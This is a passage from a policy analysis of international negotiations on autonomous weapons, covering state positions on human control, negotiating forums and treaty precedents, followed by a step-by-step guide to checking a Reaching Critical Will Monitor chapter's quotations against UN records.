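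Acheson also argues in the 2024 editorial that IHL leaves a gap because it applies in armed conflict, while police forces and border guards could use autonomous weapons at any time. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants the text to refer to human rights law for a related reason, though it told the experts that this change could wait for negotiations. Not every state would accept such a reference. Iran abstained on the 2023 resolution partly because it thought human rights did not belong in it.

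Russia's remedy is for states to carry out existing law in good faith. Yet in October 2025 its delegate accused Ukraine of violating the CCW's rules on mines and booby traps, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 15th plenary meeting* (2025). If the accusation is true, good faith is a weak safeguard, but a new treaty would depend on it just as much. Acheson blames the erosion of IHL on governments that deliberately put profit and power first, but the editorials do not explain why those governments would respect a new treaty any more than existing law.

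### Whether anyone can define human control, and check it

The experts' draft of early 2026 used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The United States would not accept "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The change matters because good faith depends on the operator's intentions, not on their ability to control the weapon. Many delegations told the United States that its wording would not protect civilians.

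In the Secretary-General's report, at least one state raised a more reasonable objection, that no single standard of control would suit every system. A missile defence at sea and a drone over a city do call for different limits. Other states answered with a list of requirements that can vary with the circumstances. They said the people in charge should know enough about the weapon and its surroundings to comply with the law, and should be able to restrict its targets, the area it covers and how long it runs, and to switch it off. So a workable definition seems possible, even if states disagree about the details.

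It is much harder to see how anyone would verify it. Two drones can look identical although one waits for an operator's approval and the other doesn't, and a software update could turn the first into the second. The two editorials, WILPF's submission and Varella's report don't address how an inspector would tell them apart. Human Rights Watch wants the experts' text to keep provisions that would make these systems traceable and explainable. Records of what a weapon did could help investigators after an attack if the government responsible handed them over.

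### Where to negotiate, and with whom

Russia called the Assembly's 2024 plan for talks in New York an attempt to start a parallel track that would undermine the expert group. It favours Geneva, arguing that all the key states developing these weapons take part there and that the group balances humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests. States outside the CCW can attend too. The United States made a similar case in 2023, adding that the CCW brings in military, legal and technical experts as well as diplomats.

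Some states that want rules also prefer Geneva. Algeria told the First Committee in October 2025 that the expert group was essential for negotiating a binding instrument and that states could no longer delay one. El Salvador and others had proposed a sixth protocol to the CCW. Singapore, which joined the convention in 2024, called the group the appropriate forum. A government that wants limits on the countries most likely to use these weapons has good reason to negotiate where those countries are represented, even though each of them can block the result.

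Acheson answered in 2024 that talks in New York would complement those in Geneva by including more states and more subjects, such as policing, bias and the arms race. Malaysia, which is outside the CCW, welcomed the New York talks when they took place. The peace research institute SIPRI (2025) suggested that states might be missing a chance to connect their talks on autonomous weapons with those on military AI. Russia may still be right that the New York talks divided effort, but they did not prevent the experts from agreeing on a text the following year.

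Stop Killer Robots cares more about starting negotiations than about which forum hosts them. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the campaign urges states that still value international law to go ahead even if others refuse, and describes a way around a veto. Under Article 8 of the CCW, any party can propose a conference to negotiate a new protocol. If a majority agrees, at least 65 parties, the conference goes ahead and is open to all states. By the campaign's count, 66 parties had already accepted the experts' draft as a basis for negotiations. However, some of them might not vote to bypass the objectors, and the paper doesn't explain how the conference would adopt a protocol. The option became more relevant in November 2026, when the review conference ended without a treaty mandate (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026).

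Earlier treaties offer some evidence on whether a treaty without the main military powers is worth having. An ICRC advocacy paper (2026) cites the CCW protocol that banned blinding laser weapons before their use became widespread. The protocol is a good precedent for acting early, but states adopted it by consensus, so it doesn't show what a treaty can do without those powers.

The bans on landmines and cluster munitions are closer comparisons, because willing states negotiated both outside the CCW. In the First Committee's 2023 votes on resolutions supporting them, Russia opposed both, while India, Israel and the United States abstained. Egypt still objected that states had concluded both treaties outside the UN. Yet some countries that never joined have restricted their own exports. India observes a moratorium on exporting landmines. Singapore stopped exporting landmines in 1998 and cluster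 munitions in 2008, close to the dates of the two treaties. Lithuania, however, planned to leave the cluster munitions treaty, which Acheson condemned in the 2024 editorial.

Autonomous weapons may be harder to control by treaty than landmines, which many armies could make or buy cheaply. WILPF expects rich countries to develop autonomous weapons and to test and use them in poorer ones. If so, many of the countries most willing to sign a treaty would have few such weapons to give up. A treaty could still discourage exports and investment, as WILPF hopes its proposed pledges would, but neither editorial explains how it would restrain a powerful country that didn't join.

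## How to check a report in the Monitor

Stop Killer Robots wanted governments to vote for Austria's 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, and Catherine Connolly of Stop Killer Robots reported on it for the Monitor. Many chapters have an author with a similar stake in the outcome. Their reports may still be accurate, and a reader can check one in six steps:

1. Find the author's name and organisation under the chapter's title, then look up what that organisation wanted from governments at the time.
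2. Separate the sentences that report a government's words from the author's own comments.
3. Open the government's written statement. If the chapter has no link to it, try RCW's archive or the document library of the UN's disarmament office.
4. Compare the quotation with the UN's own account of the meeting.
5. Look up the vote on the draft as a whole.
6. Read the explanations of vote from states that voted no or abstained.

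### What the UN publishes about a meeting

The quickest official source is the press summary, which UN staff write on the day and mark "Not an official record" at the bottom. It has about a paragraph on each speaker and is useful for finding out who spoke when, since Monitor chapters often give no date beyond "this week". But a summary can omit whole subjects. The United Nations' *Amid the Paucity of Hope, We Need the Audacity of Peace*, which covers 11 October 2023, has nothing on autonomous weapons, although the Holy See, Palestine and the ICRC all raised them that afternoon.

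Summaries can also get a speech wrong. On 10 October, Vanuatu's delegate told the committee that without international support, the country would struggle to restore its computer systems after a cyberattack. The United Nations' *Treaties Trampled, Tenets of World Order Contested* reported the delegate as saying that Vanuatu had received no support.

The verbatim record is the best source for what a delegate said aloud. It has the speeches in full, with translations of those not given in English, but it takes much longer to appear. The United Nations' *First Committee 9th meeting* (2023), the record for 11 October, mentions resolution 78/47 on ammunition, which was still a draft on 23 October according to the United Nations' *First Committee 18th meeting* (2023). UN staff must therefore have finished the earlier record weeks after the meeting, too late for anyone writing for that Saturday's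 Monitor to use it.

Verbatim records contain errors too. The United Nations' *First Committee 8th meeting* (2023), from 10 October, quotes Ethiopia's delegate as saying "can curse with the Secretary-General", presumably a mistake for "concur". In the same record, France's delegate refers to resolution 78/16 as last year's, although the Assembly's 78th session had only just begun. Delegations can submit corrections, and the UN then reissues the record online. The records omit speeches by non-governmental organisations because the chair suspends the formal meeting while they speak.

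Some recent meetings also have automatic transcripts of the UN's recordings. These are unofficial and contain mistakes. They are useful for finding a passage, but anyone who wants to quote it should listen to the recording first.

A quotation can be genuine and still not appear in the verbatim record, because written statements are often longer than the speeches delegates have time to give. On 10 October the chair interrupted Spain for running over. Later that month, when the chair had 205 speakers left to fit into four days, the European Union's delegate read out what he called an "abridged statement" and promised to provide the full version.

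### Checking the quotations of 14 October 2023

Connolly's chapter on autonomous weapons is about 750 words long. It reports that Austria had tabled its draft resolution, lists ten of the co-sponsors, and then mostly quotes speakers who wanted new law. The same month, Stop Killer Robots (2023) published a leaflet urging all states to support the resolution.

Connolly took the ICRC's words from its full written statement, the ICRC's *The international community must restore the vision of disarmament* (2023). Checking that quotation and six others against the UN's accounts gives these results:

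| Speaker | In the verbatim record | In another official text |
|---|---|---|
| Holy See | Same words | Not needed |
| Costa Rica | Same meaning, in a translation from Spanish | Not needed |
| Haiti | Same meaning, in a translation from French | Not needed |
| Palestine | Different wording, in a translation from Arabic | Nothing in the press summary |
| ICRC | A shorter speech, without some of the quoted text | All of it in the written statement |
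| Kiribati | Nothing on autonomous weapons | The same demands in the press summary |
| Equatorial Guinea | Nothing on autonomous weapons | Nothing in the press summary |

Kiribati's recorded speech is mostly about nuclear tests on Christmas Island. But UN press staff reported that Kiribati had called on states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and systems that target humans, and Connolly quotes the same call. Most likely the press staff and Connolly both worked from a written text, and the delegate said something else in the room. The quotation is probably genuine, but it is probably inaccurate to write that Kiribati "said" it.

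Kiribati's words are also nearly identical to the ICRC's. The ICRC wanted states to "expressly prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons" and "systems designed or used to target humans". Kiribati spoke a day before the ICRC, so its diplomats may have borrowed from earlier ICRC statements. Connolly presents the two separately, so a reader could easily mistake shared wording for independent agreement.

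The quotation from Equatorial Guinea may also come from a written text. Neither UN account supports the quotation, so a writer should find that text before repeating it.

In Palestine's case, the translation affects which policy the country appears to support. Connolly reports that Palestine wants a complete ban on autonomous weapons that "cannot be meaningfully controlled". In the UN's English version, Palestine asks for human control over autonomous weapons and then adds that "such weapons must be totally banned", which sounds like a ban on all of them. Connolly's version fits the rest of the speech better, because Palestine also wanted controls on the systems already in place, and these would make little sense under a total ban.

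Connolly quotes the ICRC accurately but starts one quotation in the middle of a sentence. In the chapter, the ICRC tells states to "go beyond merely recalling existing legal frameworks" and negotiate a binding instrument. Just before that, the ICRC acknowledged that the expert group in Geneva had set out a structure of non-binding rules, which could form the basis for new ones. Omitting this makes the Geneva talks look less productive than the ICRC considered them. A reader who checked only the verbatim record would not have found the omission, because the ICRC's speaker skipped that passage too.

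### The claim about first-time speakers

Connolly writes that four states outside the CCW (Haiti, Equatorial Guinea, Kiribati and Vanuatu) spoke about autonomous weapons at the committee that week, "some for the first time", but does not say which.

Haiti and Vanuatu did speak about autonomous weapons, but the recorded speeches of Kiribati and Equatorial Guinea don't mention them. Kiribati also wasn't new to the subject, since it was one of the 70 states behind the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) a year earlier. Haiti and Equatorial Guinea aren't listed in that statement, so the claim could be true of one or both. Settling this would require searching the records of earlier sessions.

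The detail matters because Connolly concludes from it that talks on autonomous weapons need to include more than the CCW's members. Two of the four speeches support this conclusion less well than the chapter suggests. It may still be right, since Vanuatu called for an international framework on these weapons and had no vote in the CCW.

### Who is missing, and who gets one sentence

At least three other states raised autonomous weapons on 10 October. Algeria backed the urgent negotiation of a binding instrument. Spain supported proposals to prohibit systems that operate without human control and to regulate the rest. Djibouti wanted an international solution to counter the use of these weapons. Connolly mentions none of them. All three would have strengthened the chapter's case, so lack of space or time explains the omissions better than bias does. Because of these omissions, a count of supporters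 taken from the chapter would be too low.

The states that favoured the expert group get a single sentence of 37 words, with no reasons. Connolly names Belgium, Brazil, Israel and France. A reader could take them for the opposition, but their positions had little in common:

- Belgium was an original co-sponsor of Austria's draft, as Connolly notes earlier in the chapter. It planned to keep working for consensus in the CCW at the same time.
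- France considered the CCW an appropriate place to make progress, and wanted its members to give the expert group an "enhanced negotiating mandate".
- Brazil, in its recorded speech, only credited the group with "substantive results" over the past year.
- Israel spoke on 9 October, the day covered by the United Nations' *First Committee Meets under Dark Shadow of War in Europe*, so its reasons are in the record of a different meeting.

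The chapter's most serious omission is France's position. France agreed with the campaign that rules were needed, but it disagreed about the forum and wanted the negotiations held in Geneva.

### Looking up the vote

The committee voted on 1 November, 18 days after the chapter came out. CADE lists Israel as abstaining, so Belgium and Israel, which Connolly mentions in the same sentence, did not vote the same way. The United Nations counted 21 separate votes on conventional weapons at that meeting, so a reader should check that a vote count is for the whole draft.

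Reaching Critical Will's results page for 2023 names the delegations that explained their votes on each draft, and the verbatim record of the meeting contains their reasons. Checking both matters most for a chapter written before a vote, because the objectors may not have explained themselves by then.

### Where the slant shows

The clearest sign is that Connolly's closing appeal for a treaty is more than three times as long as the sentence on the expert group's supporters. The appeal includes unattributed sentences, such as "there is no time for delay", which stand as the chapter's own view.

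Word choice can also show which side a writer takes. Connolly calls the draft "historic". The word is defensible, since this was the Assembly's first resolution on the subject, but Costa Rica, a co-sponsor, recommended the draft to other states on the ground that it only requested a report. Connolly also writes that Costa Rica's statement "highlighted why human control must be maintained", which treats Costa Rica's opinion as established, whereas "argued that" would have left the question open.

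Some campaign arguments are harder to spot because they look like observations. Connolly says the need to hear from states outside the CCW was "evident again this week". Stop Killer Robots made the same point in its leaflet to win votes for the resolution, calling the Assembly an "inclusive and accessible forum".

The quotations are more reliable. Of the seven in the table, only Equatorial Guinea's has no support in any official text. Connolly was also right about the tabling of the draft and Belgium's co-sponsorship. The slant is mostly in the text around the quotations. A reader who ignores the adjectives and the last paragraph still gets a useful but incomplete list of who said what.

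### Whether the label and the links are enough

The Monitor discloses whose views it publishes. The cover of Reaching Critical Will's issue describes the contents as "civil society perspectives", and Connolly's organisation appears beside Connolly's name at the top of the chapter. Newspapers are often less open about their contributors' interests. But readers can't learn from these disclosures that the ICRC's sentence originally had another half, or that France wanted negotiations.

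The links are less useful for checking a report. Connolly's chapter has only two, one to a civil society statement and the other to the website of the campaign's research arm. Acheson's editorial in the same issue does better, with links to Israel's statement, one of its replies and a UN video of the debate. The weapons chapters could add similar links with little effort, which would spare readers most of the searching described above.

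### When to cite something else

Connolly's chapter is better than the UN's press summary for finding out who raised autonomous weapons on 11 October 2023, and it came out weeks before the verbatim record. It also covers the campaigners' speeches, which the record omits. The Monitor is a good place to start for this kind of question, especially on subjects that UN press staff tend to pass over.

A writer quoting a government should cite its written statement or the verbatim record, and specify which, since the two can differ as much as Kiribati's did. Checking a claim that a state has changed its position or spoken for the first time requires the records of earlier years. A state's reasons for opposing a resolution should come from its own explanation of vote. If the Monitor is the only source for a quotation, it is safest to attribute it to the chapter's author by name and mention the author's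 organisation.
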